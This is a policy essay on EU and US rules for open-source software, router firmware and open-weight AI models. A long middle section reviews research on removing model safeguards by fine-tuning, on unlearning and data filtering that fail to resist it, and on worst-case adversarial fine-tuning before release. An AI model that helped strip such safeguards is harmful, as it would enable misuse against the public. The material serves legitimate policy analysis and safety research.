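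For weights, the hardest of these requirements is the burden of proof. The government can later approve a release it wrongly refused, though the developer and the public lose something in the meantime, but it cannot recall the copies once it has wrongly allowed a release. This favours caution before a release, but First Amendment law requires the government to justify waiting.

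## Open-source software and locked routers in security law

American export law exempts public encryption code even if its developer makes money from it, but making money matters much more in European security law. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security duties for software and connected devices, and places most of them on whoever supplies the product commercially. Volunteers who give code away have no duties under it, but a firm that builds their code into a product is responsible for that code. American regulators took almost the opposite approach to Wi-Fi routers in 2015, when they asked makers to stop owners from changing the radio settings. At least one large maker responded by blocking all outside software.

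### What a manufacturer must do

The Act covers hardware and software that people use with a connection to a device or network. The manufacturer is whoever develops such a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under their own name. Its duties start at the design stage and continue for years after the sale:

1. The manufacturer assesses the security risks and designs the product to deal with them. The product must go on sale with secure default settings and without known vulnerabilities that attackers could use in practice.
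2. It checks the components that it gets from others and draws up a list of the software inside the product.
3. It documents all this, puts the product through an assessment and attaches the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU rules. Makers of most products can carry out the assessment themselves, but "important" products such as routers, operating systems and password managers face a stricter procedure.
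4. It fixes vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Security updates are normally free.
5. It sends the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in the product. A fuller notice follows within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Similar deadlines apply to severe security incidents.

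Only the reporting duties have begun so far. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, manufacturers have had to report since September 11, 2026, including on products they were already selling. The other duties start on December 11, 2027.

Products already on the market by then will be exempt from most of the Act unless someone substantially modifies them later. The exemption applies to each router individually, so a maker that keeps producing an old model must make the new units comply. For downloadable software, the date of a version's first commercial release applies to every later copy. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a draft from March, treats the developer as having released a "virtually infinite" number of copies at once. A version first sold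 in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from the main duties even when someone buys it in 2030.

### When open-source software falls outside the Act

Open-source software is outside the Act unless someone supplies it commercially. Charging a price is the clearest sign of commercial supply. A developer that gives its software away may still be acting commercially if it uses the software as a platform for selling other services, profits from technical support, or requires users to provide personal data for purposes other than improving security or compatibility.

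The Commission published its final guidance on these borderline cases on July 27, 2026. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a donation link does not make a project commercial, even if the donations exceed its costs, unless the donation works in practice as a price for access. Developers can also offer paid support as a separate option without bringing the software under the Act.

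Both points are more favourable to developers than the Act's preamble, which mentions donations and support fees that exceed costs as possible signs of commercial activity. A project funded by support contracts is probably safe, but the guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The guidance is stricter about what counts as open source, and requires the source code to be public. If a firm shows its code only to paying customers, its software doesn't qualify, even under an open-source licence.

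The people or organisations that publish a project and control its releases are responsible for it. A programmer who contributes an improvement to someone else's project has no duties under the Act, however important the improvement.

Firms that sell open-source software have the full duties of a manufacturer, with one concession. cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an unofficial summary, notes that open-source products classed as important can use the lighter assessment for ordinary products. A firm selling an open-source password manager could therefore avoid the stricter procedure that a closed-source competitor faces.

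The main exemption does not depend on how secure the software is. A volunteer's badly written program is as exempt as a well-tested one, and it stays exempt even if someone removes its protections. EU legislators dealt with the danger from insecure exempt software by giving duties to other people.

### The three duties of a steward

Some open-source projects have no seller but are backed by an organisation, often a foundation that hosts the code and steers its development. The Act calls such an organisation an open-source software steward if it gives sustained support to software intended for commercial use and plays a main role in keeping the project going. Only a legal person, such as a company or a foundation, can be a steward, so an individual volunteer does not qualify.

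Article 24 gives stewards three duties:

- They must adopt and document a security policy that encourages secure development, proper handling of vulnerabilities and the sharing of information about them.
- They must cooperate with the authorities on request and provide the documents that describe this policy.
- They must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that they take part in developing the software. They must also report severe incidents that affect the systems they provide for its development.

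All three duties start on December 11, 2027. Stewards therefore have fifteen months longer than manufacturers before they must report anything.

Stewards may not put the CE mark on software they support, because nobody has checked it against the manufacturer's requirements. The authorities cannot fine a steward for breaking these rules, and the Act's preamble asks member states not to impose other financial penalties. This immunity from fines is reasonable for a charity with a few staff, but it can also protect a large company. The guidance treats a firm that sells one version of a program and gives away a nearly identical one as a steward for the free version.

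The boundaries of the steward role are still a little unclear. The *Stewards Playbook* from OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, notes that not every project needs a steward and that one steward may support several projects. An industry coalition wanted the Commission to confirm that organisations giving only incidental help are not stewards, but the final guidance does not, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*. A company that occasionally lends a programmer to a project might reasonably worry about this, although the definition requires sustained support, which should protect it.

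### Who takes on the missing duties

When a manufacturer builds open-source code into a product, it must check that the code does not compromise the product's security. The checks depend on the risk. A manufacturer might look at how regularly the code receives security updates, search public databases for known vulnerabilities, or run its own tests.

The manufacturer must make its own product secure with the free component inside, and keep it secure for the whole support period, but it does not have to make the component itself a compliant product. If it finds a vulnerability in the component, it must tell the component's maintainers, fix the problem in its own product, and share with them any fix it has written. Volunteer maintainers have no duty to accept the fix or even to reply.

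This puts the cost on firms that have income from the product. It could also waste effort, since a hundred firms that use the same library might each check it separately. To reduce this duplication, the Act lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes to certify the security of open-source software, and firms that use the software could pay for the certification.

Duties can also pass to whoever changes a finished product. A substantial modification is a change that affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. Anyone who makes such a change and then supplies the product commercially becomes its manufacturer. (EU law on AI models has a related rule for people who modify them.)

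The size of the change matters less than its effect on risk. A security fix usually doesn't count, even if it rewrites a lot of code, and neither does a new set of icons. A small new feature may count if it gives attackers another way in and the original maker didn't allow for it when assessing the risks.

According to the preamble to the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, the 2024 Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable to pay compensation for damage caused by unsafe products, even when they are not at fault. A failure to provide security updates can trigger that liability. The Directive covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026.

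The Directive's rules on open-source software closely match those of the Act. It does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a product and a defect in the software causes damage, the injured person can claim from the manufacturer but not from the volunteer who developed it. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market is liable as a manufacturer.

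### A volunteer's library in a router

Suppose that in 2028 a volunteer writes a small library that helps devices look up web addresses, and publishes it for free. A foundation hosts the code and organises its development. A router maker includes the library in its routers and gives the foundation money every year. A reseller buys some of these routers, adds a feature that lets its own staff control them remotely, and sells them to small businesses.

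| Who | Role under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | None | None |
| Foundation | Open-source software steward | Keep a security policy, cooperate with the authorities, report some vulnerabilities and incidents |
| Router maker | Manufacturer | All the manufacturer's duties for the router, with the library inside it |
| Reseller | Manufacturer of the changed routers | All the manufacturer's duties, probably for the whole router |

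Many open-source developers are neither manufacturers nor stewards, according to *OSS and the CRA* (Bursell, 2025), and the volunteer is one of them. Publishing the code does not count as putting it on the market, and adding a donation link would not change that. Charging for the library would make the volunteer a manufacturer.

The foundation is a steward partly because of the router maker's yearly payments. Under the Act, regular funding from a firm that uses the software is a sign that the software is intended for commercial use. A foundation that only gave the volunteer a small one-off grant would probably have no duties.

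If attackers use a flaw in the library to break into routers, the router maker has 24 hours from learning of the attacks to warn the authorities. It must also tell the library's maintainers about the flaw, repair its own routers and pass on any fix it has written. The foundation must report the attacks as well if it takes part in developing the library. The volunteer doesn't have to help.

The reseller also has to deal with the flaw, because the remote-control feature is very likely a substantial modification. Most people who modify a product take on duties only for the part they changed, unless the change affects the security of the whole product. The article on importers and distributors has no such limit, so the reseller may be responsible for the entire router. If it had sold the routers unchanged under the maker's brand, it would only have had to check the CE mark and some paperwork.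 Putting its own brand on them would have made it a manufacturer even without a technical change.

Of the four, only the router maker clearly has duties in December 2026, and those are limited to reporting, so it is too early to know whether firms will check free components carefully. The Commission's first evaluation of the Act is due by December 2030.

The Act's text leaves a gap, though. If a home user downloads the library directly, no firm has checked it for them. If someone strips out the library's security features and posts the altered copy for free, that person isn't supplying it commercially and does not become a manufacturer. The Act can reach a foreign router maker through the European company that imports its routers, but a free download from abroad has no importer. Making integrators responsible works only when the authorities can identify an integrator that has something to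 sell.

### How American router makers came to block new firmware

A Wi-Fi router that transmits too strongly can interfere with nearby equipment. Countries allow different frequencies and power levels, and CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi Gear with Changeable Country Code Draws $200,000 Penalty and More* (2016) explains that making a separate model for each country would be very difficult for manufacturers. Software settings can adapt the same router to each country's limits, but an owner may be able to change those settings.

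Many owners replace the maker's firmware, the software built into the router, with an open-source version such as OpenWrt. They may want extra features, or security fixes for a model the maker no longer supports. The new firmware may also let them exceed the radio limits.

In March 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment in the United States, issued security requirements for router software. It wanted makers to keep users from changing the radio settings in the 5 GHz band, one of the two main bands that Wi-Fi used. A maker could in principle protect those settings and leave the rest of the firmware open, but blocking outside firmware altogether was simpler, and TP-Link did so. Lunarsoft's *FCC forces TP-Link to support open source firmware on routers*, which reproduces an Ars Technica report, says the later settlement confirmed that TP-Link had complied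 with the 5 GHz rules through updates that blocked outside firmware.

Not all other makers followed. Asus said it would keep supporting people who modify their routers, according to Techdirt's *FCC Demands TP-Link Support Open Source Third-Party Firmware On Its Routers* (2016). Engadget's *TP-Link settles with the FCC over risky WiFi router power levels* (2016) notes that the FCC did not ask Linksys to block unofficial firmware either.

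The digital rights group EFF objected that the 2015 policy had locked open-source developers out of wireless routers entirely, though it accepted that the FCC had not intended this. The objection is strong because most changes people make to a router's firmware have nothing to do with its radio, and some make the router more secure. An owner who can't install other firmware depends on the maker for every fix, even for models it no longer sells.

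Still, the FCC had a practical reason to put the duty on manufacturers. It can inspect a few dozen companies much more easily than it can find one household whose router is transmitting too strongly. That justifies making companies protect the radio settings, but not locking the rest of the router.

### The TP-Link settlement

The FCC announced a settlement with TP-Link on August 1, 2016, over a different problem. The company had sold routers with a country setting that American users could change, which let the routers transmit above the permitted power. The routers violated the rules for the older 2.4 GHz band, not the 2015 requirements. The case also provides little evidence about the dangers of open-source firmware, because TP-Link itself had supplied the setting.

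TP-Link agreed to pay $200,000, stop selling the offending routers and set up a compliance programme. CommLawBlog described the fine as high for this kind of violation but far from a record.

The company also agreed to work with open-source developers and chip makers so that customers could install other firmware. It had to look for ways to allow this on 5 GHz routers while protecting the radio settings. Lunarsoft's account suggests that TP-Link accepted this work in exchange for avoiding further penalties.

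EFF reported that TP-Link would be "required to allow" other firmware. The Benton Institute's *FCC Reaches $200,000 Settlement With TP-Link In Wi-Fi Router Investigation* describes weaker terms, which commit the company to work with others towards that goal. TP-Link could have kept that commitment without allowing other firmware on a particular model.

Next TV's *FCC Settles WiFi Router Power Investigation* reports that the FCC still required TP-Link to take reasonable measures to keep users from exceeding the power limits. Travis LeBlanc, the head of the FCC's enforcement bureau, said in a statement carried by SpeedGuide that makers must protect the radio settings but that "users are otherwise free to customize their routers". If the FCC had said this from the start, makers would have had less reason to lock the entire router.

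The European Act seems to give owners more freedom to change their devices. It requires products to protect their programs and settings against changes "not authorised by the user", which on its face protects owners from intruders and lets them install whatever they like. European makers may still be tempted to lock their routers, because a locked device is easier to keep secure for five years.

When a regulator tells makers to prevent one harmful change, some will prevent every change if that is cheaper. A maker can block only the harmful change only if the safeguard can be separated from the rest of the product. A router's radio limits can be kept separate from the software that owners want to replace, which is presumably why the settlement involved the chip makers. An open-weight model's refusals are stored in the same weights as its useful abilities, so a developer strictly required to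 prevent users from removing the refusals might have to keep the weights private.

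## How well safeguards in open-weight models survive modification

A router maker can lock the radio settings and leave the rest of the firmware open, but developers of open-weight models have no equally reliable lock. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo even safeguards designed to resist it.

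People remove safeguards on a large scale. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards, and they report that altered image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A person who wants an altered model may need little skill, because a more capable team can alter a model once and post the result for anyone to download.

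Users can also weaken safeguards unintentionally. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data can weaken a model's refusals. A law firm that trains a model on its own contracts may end up with a less cautious model without knowing it. Under the EU AI Act, the firm would take on a model provider's duties only if the change were significant.

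Researchers have been looking for safeguards that last longer. The most promising one so far takes effect before the model has learned anything.

### Filtering the training data

Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining, and mostly teach it to refuse harmful requests afterwards. By then the model may already contain a lot of information about dangerous subjects. Pretraining data filtering removes documents on those subjects before training begins, so an attacker who gets past the refusals should find little to recover.

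The fullest public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models had the same design and differed mainly in which documents the researchers had removed from the training data.

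The researchers' filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms associated with biological threats and kept those with fewer than two, which were more than 90 percent of the collection. A small language model that they had trained on labelled examples then classified the rest, with the aim of keeping harmless biology. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computation that went into training the main model.

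The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8 percent of the main collection. A milder version added the second stage for the last part of training, where it removed about 5 percent of documents instead of 9.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. Tests like this are easy to game. Always picking the longest answer on this one scores 46 percent, while random guessing would score 25. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a second version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They showed no loss in unrelated abilities, such as common-sense reasoning or general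 knowledge outside biology.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustment to the weights), more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the defences added after training.

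Each attack of ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training data would be harder to get. The harmless stand-in they used, together with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a dangerous dataset might take more expertise. Casper and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, are less sure that a shortage of data would be much of an obstacle.

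### Where filtering falls short

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that a user gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions, and the filtered models answered them well when given research abstracts containing the answers. Adding circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this at first, but no combination of defences worked once the attacker had also fine-tuned the model.

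How much this matters depends on whether someone who can find the right text still needs a model to read it. O'Brien and colleagues think a model would add little for such a person. Casper and colleagues are more cautious, because human experts search their own field better than novices do, and a model that knows a subject may likewise find and use material that one without that knowledge would miss. They knew of no direct test of this on large models.

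Filtering training data seems to work for precise technical knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. It works less well for general tendencies, such as abusive language or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, because a model can learn these from almost anywhere. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, so a developer who filtered out what attackers use would probably also remove some of what defenders need, and lose customers who want a good programming assistant.

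OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is less encouraging. The company filtered some hazardous material out of the training data and cut several biology collections roughly in half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that cut.

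The two results are compatible. Half of a large biology collection still gives a model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all of the dangerous material. But their models were small, had no chatbot training, and were weaker than other open models of the same size. Nobody has shown publicly that such thorough filtering works as well in a model the size of gpt-oss, and a larger model might piece together more from whatever the filter misses.

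O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping to make the models even harder to retrain than filtering alone did. Instead, it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### The record of unlearning

A developer who has already trained a model on dangerous material can try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. Some versions simulate attacks during this training to make the removed knowledge harder to restore.

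Developers of these methods often report that their models withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best last only several hundred training steps when other researchers test them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

One explanation is that safeguards trained into a model after it has acquired knowledge mostly hide that knowledge without destroying it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* draws this conclusion from tests of earlier methods. The explanation also fits the finding that fine-tuning on harmless text can undo these safeguards, since unrelated text could not restore knowledge that had been destroyed.

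Weak testing explains some of the gap between inventors' and outsiders' results. A defence that holds against one kind of attack may fail against another, or against the same attack with different settings, and an inventor can't try them all. Researchers also use different units to measure what an attack requires (steps, tokens, computing power or human effort), so it is hard to say exactly how much better one defence is than another, and just as hard to write a legal minimum for tamper resistance.

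Few developers say they use these methods. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, if only in a sentence or two, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. Some developers may have trained for tamper resistance without saying so, but they had little reason to use a method with such poor results.

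### Modules that a developer can leave out

A developer who filters a model's training data has to choose one level of knowledge for all users. A vaccine laboratory might need a model with knowledge of virology that the public version should not have. Training a separate model for each group would solve the problem but would be enormously expensive.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a cheaper way. The team comes mostly from the AI company AE Studio, with two members from Anthropic. They add small modules to an ordinary network, one for each sensitive subject, and control which parts learn from which text:

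1. When the model trains on general text, the main network learns from it. Now and then a randomly chosen module is switched on as well, so that the main network gets used to working with or without the modules.
2. When the model trains on virology, the virology module always learns from it. The main network learns from it only some of the time, and the other modules not at all.
3. After training, the developer deletes the virology module from any copy that should not have the knowledge.

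One training run can produce a version for each combination of subjects. With five versions, the method took a fifth as much compute as training five filtered models.

The researchers measured what a model had kept or lost with a "compute ratio". In simplified form:

compute ratio = training the standard model needs to match the tested model ÷ the standard model's full training

A ratio of 1 means the tested model predicts text on a subject as well as a standard model trained on everything. A ratio of 0.6 means it does only as well as the standard model did 60 percent of the way through training. An ideal method would score at least 1 on subjects the developer wants to keep and 0 on the rest.

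In a first experiment on children's stories, the model scored 0.99 on stories about alien encounters with the module for those stories still in place. On stories about deadlines, whose module the researchers had removed, it scored 0.61, close to the 0.65 of a model that had never trained on them. Both of these lower scores are well above zero, presumably because a model trained on thousands of other stories can predict a new kind fairly well. General performance was 0.94, slightly lower than the 0.96 achieved with filtering.

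A more realistic experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that represented a company's private code. The modular model again kept about as much wanted knowledge, and lost about as much unwanted knowledge, as models trained separately on filtered data. When only some documents were labeled, it removed the unwanted subjects far better than filtering did, which is useful because nobody can label a web-sized collection perfectly.

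Roland and colleagues then repeated the comparison in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. On the removed subjects, larger models fell further behind models trained on everything, while the loss on the subjects they kept stayed small. That is a good sign for still larger models, though gpt-oss-120b has more than 20 times as many parameters as the largest model they trained.

The removed knowledge was also about as hard to restore by retraining as in filtered models, and much harder than after unlearning. But the attack was mild, using about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data could recover some of the knowledge even from filtered models.

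For an open release, a developer could publish the main network and offer the sensitive modules only through a hosted service. Downloaders could not switch a missing module back on, but they could try to train a replacement. They could presumably also supply the missing information in their questions, as with a filtered model.

### Testing a model at its worst

Because safeguards may not last, a developer also needs to know how dangerous its model would be without them. Many developers of open models have reported how often a new model refuses harmful requests, but these refusal rates don't show how dangerous the model could become once other people modify it. They probably understate the danger more for larger models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and one stripped of them widens as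 models get larger.

In worst-case testing, the developer fine-tunes a private copy of its model before release to make it as harmful as possible, then measures what the copy can do. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b in 2025, testing both biology and cybersecurity. It assumed an attacker with real expertise and a seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

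The researchers first made a copy of the model that almost never refused requests and had lost little of its general ability. They then trained further copies to be as skilled as possible in each field. They compared these with o3, a leading closed OpenAI model, and in biology also with three Chinese open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The biology copy beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but it was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the DeepSeek model.

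The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3, and none of the models, including o3, could complete an attack on a simulated computer network without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of a set of professional-level hacking challenges.

OpenAI rates a model's ability in biology "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this fine-tuning. The company then published the weights.

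The study's weaknesses bias its results in both directions. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models, so it probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what they could already do. But it also used small training sets and simple tools, and did not restore the biology data it had filtered out earlier. A real attacker might do better, and can keep trying for years after the release with newly invented techniques, so a developer's worst-case test may not reveal the worst possible result.

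### What the gpt-oss result implies now

OpenAI's conclusion depended on the models available in August 2025 and doesn't carry over to today's open models. The company had rated o3 below High, but that July it had begun treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also added protections to new models in 2025, because the companies could not rule out through testing that the models would help people make biological weapons. If open models are less than a year behind closed ones, the best of them have probably reached that level by now.

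The cybersecurity results are even more out of date. By June 2026, the US government had restricted Claude Fable 5 because of concerns about what it could do with software vulnerabilities.

Comparing a new model with existing open ones is also less reassuring once the existing ones are dangerous. A developer could correctly find that its model adds almost no risk and still publish one more model that can help a novice build a weapon. Wallace and colleagues anticipated this problem and advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. They also warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace.

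Worst-case testing has been slow to spread. Casper and colleagues reviewed the leading open models of 2025 and found that gpt-oss was the only one whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese company Z.ai helped write, now calls worst-case testing a necessary step for open releases.

In August 2026, Z.ai also delayed publishing the weights of its model GLM-5.3, citing the risk of misuse. It first let selected security partners evaluate the model, then opened hosted access more widely, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. A staged release lets the developer reconsider before the weights are public, but it doesn't make the safeguards any harder to remove afterwards.

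### How long a withheld ability stays withheld

A closed developer can keep a dangerous ability away from the public by filtering requests, checking customers or not releasing the model. This works only until someone publishes an open model with the same ability.

The best open models lag the best closed ones by a short time, and the gap has been shrinking. Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year in their 2026 report. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* used general benchmark scores to put the overall gap at about three months in early December. The last two estimates measure different things, so they don't show that the gap halved in two months.

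Suppose a company finds in January that its new closed model can break into well-protected networks, and decides to offer it only to approved customers. If open models continue to trail closed ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months, an open model with a similar ability will appear in July or August. Its developer may have trained it to refuse requests to break into networks, but users will be able to remove the refusals.

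Data filtering offers limited protection because anyone who wants the missing knowledge can use an unfiltered open model of similar strength. Filtering does not protect the public for long unless every developer near the frontier does it.

Benchmark gaps between open and closed models are a rough guide to how dangerous the open ones are. An open model may match a closed one on general tests and still be worse at the step an attacker finds hard. The largest open models also need expensive equipment to run and fine-tune, so well-funded groups are likely to benefit from them first.

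Even a few months can help software makers, who can use the closed model to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers have an equivalent model. But protection against biological threats, such as vaccine stockpiles, usually takes much longer to build.

### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

Closed models share part of the problem, because customers can weaken refusals through hosted fine-tuning, which OpenAI has offered for GPT-5. But the provider runs the training, so it can inspect and reject training examples, and monitor or withdraw the altered model afterwards.

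These checks are far from perfect. Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised harmful examples as an unsolved problem, and a provider with many customers will have to leave most of the checking to software.

A closed model would lose all these protections if someone stole its weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they warn that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A thief could remove the refusals from a stolen model as easily as from a published one, and the stolen model would probably be more capable. Data filtering would still offer some protection, because the model would never have learned the filtered material.

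## The EU AI Act's open-source exemptions

The EU AI Act's open-source exemptions depend on the licence, what the developer publishes and whether users have to pay, not on safeguards that users can remove. Developers of the most capable models lose the exemptions for models. The Act is weaker on what happens after release, because a person who removes a model's safeguards will almost never take on a provider's duties.

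### What the Act waives and what it keeps

The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. A system is a working application, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and a model is the trained component inside it. The provider of either is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, even free of charge.

Article 2(12) deals with systems. As reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it exempts systems under free and open-source licences from the whole Act, except for:

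- systems that fall under the bans in Article 5, such as those for social scoring
- high-risk systems, which include software for sorting job applications
- systems that fall under Article 50, which requires chatbots to identify themselves and deepfakes to carry labels.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* gives the new start date as December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until then, the rules don't apply to recruitment tools, whether open-source or closed.

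Articles 53(2) and 54(6) deal with general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out which duties they waive:

| Duty | Ordinary model | Exempt open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to firms that build the model into their systems | Yes | No | Yes |
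| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | No | No | Yes |

The exemption is fairly modest. It frees providers of open models from paperwork and from appointing a representative, but it does not remove any safety requirement. Under these rules, even closed models do not have to refuse dangerous requests unless they are in the systemic-risk class.

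### Licence, payment and publication

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a model qualifies for the open-source exemptions. They don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model. A developer loses it by limiting the model to research or non-commercial use, forbidding redistribution, or requiring companies with many users to get a separate licence. Meta's licence for Llama 3, for example, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, so it apparently would not qualify.

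A developer can impose some limits and keep the exemption. It may require credit, or require people who distribute changed versions to use the same terms. It may also verify users for security, and forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, such as weapons work, provided the restriction is proportionate and objective.

The developer also can't charge for access, directly or indirectly. Making commercial users pay while academics use the model for free counts as charging, and so does offering the model only on a website with paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data counts too, unless the developer needs it strictly for the model's security. But a developer may sell optional support, or a premium version with more features, and still qualify as long as the free model remains fully usable.

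Finally, the developer must publish the weights, the model's architecture and information on how to use it. The usage information must cover the model's capabilities and limitations and the technical means for building it into a system. The developer does not have to publish the training code or the training data.

### Why the most capable models lose the exemption

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10^25 computational operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that level if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. For many large language models, the guidelines estimate the computation with a simple formula:

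training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, so its developer could use the exemption. With 24 trillion tokens, a model of the same size would slightly exceed the 10^25 threshold.

Once a developer knows that a model will pass the threshold of 10^25 operations, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. The developer may argue that the model doesn't belong in the class because it is not among the most advanced. The Commission expects the meaning of "most advanced" to change as AI improves, so a model above the threshold could eventually qualify for the exemption. That is sensible if older models add little to the risk that newer ones already pose, but the arrival of a better model doesn't make an older one less dangerous in itself.

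However, the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to remove a highly capable model from the class. It counts them only towards the developer's duty to reduce the risks. Training a frontier model to refuse requests therefore doesn't move it to a lighter tier, unlike adding atropine to diphenoxylate tablets, which puts them in a lighter schedule.

Openness isn't enough to exempt a very capable model either, because publishing the model may reduce the need for paperwork but doesn't reduce the harm it could do.

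### When a modifier becomes a provider

A downstream modifier is a person or firm that changes a product after its maker has released it. The Act doesn't specify when a downstream modifier of a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version. The Commission thinks this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

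The Commission apparently didn't revise this threshold in 2026. A legal update on Mondaq dates the guidelines to July 18, 2026, but the year looks like a mistake for 2025.

Safeguard removal requires far less computation than this. Take a systemic-risk model with 70 billion parameters, and someone who fine-tunes it on one million tokens:

1. The threshold is at least 10^25 ÷ 3, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.
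2. The fine-tuning takes about 6 × 70 billion × 1 million, or 4.2 × 10^17 operations.
3. The fine-tuning is therefore about eight million times too small to reach the threshold.

One million tokens is ample for undoing a model's safeguards, which can take fewer than 100 examples. Much heavier attacks also stay below the threshold of a third of the original training. The 300-million-token attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 0.05 percent, some 600 times less.

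The Commission had a good reason to set a high threshold, which was to let most people adapt models without becoming providers. It admitted that few modifications would currently reach it. A lower threshold wouldn't solve the problem either, because computation measures the amount of training rather than its purpose. A law firm that trains a model on its contracts may use more computation than someone who removes the model's refusals. The Cyber Resilience Act handles this better because its test is based on how a change affects a product's risk.

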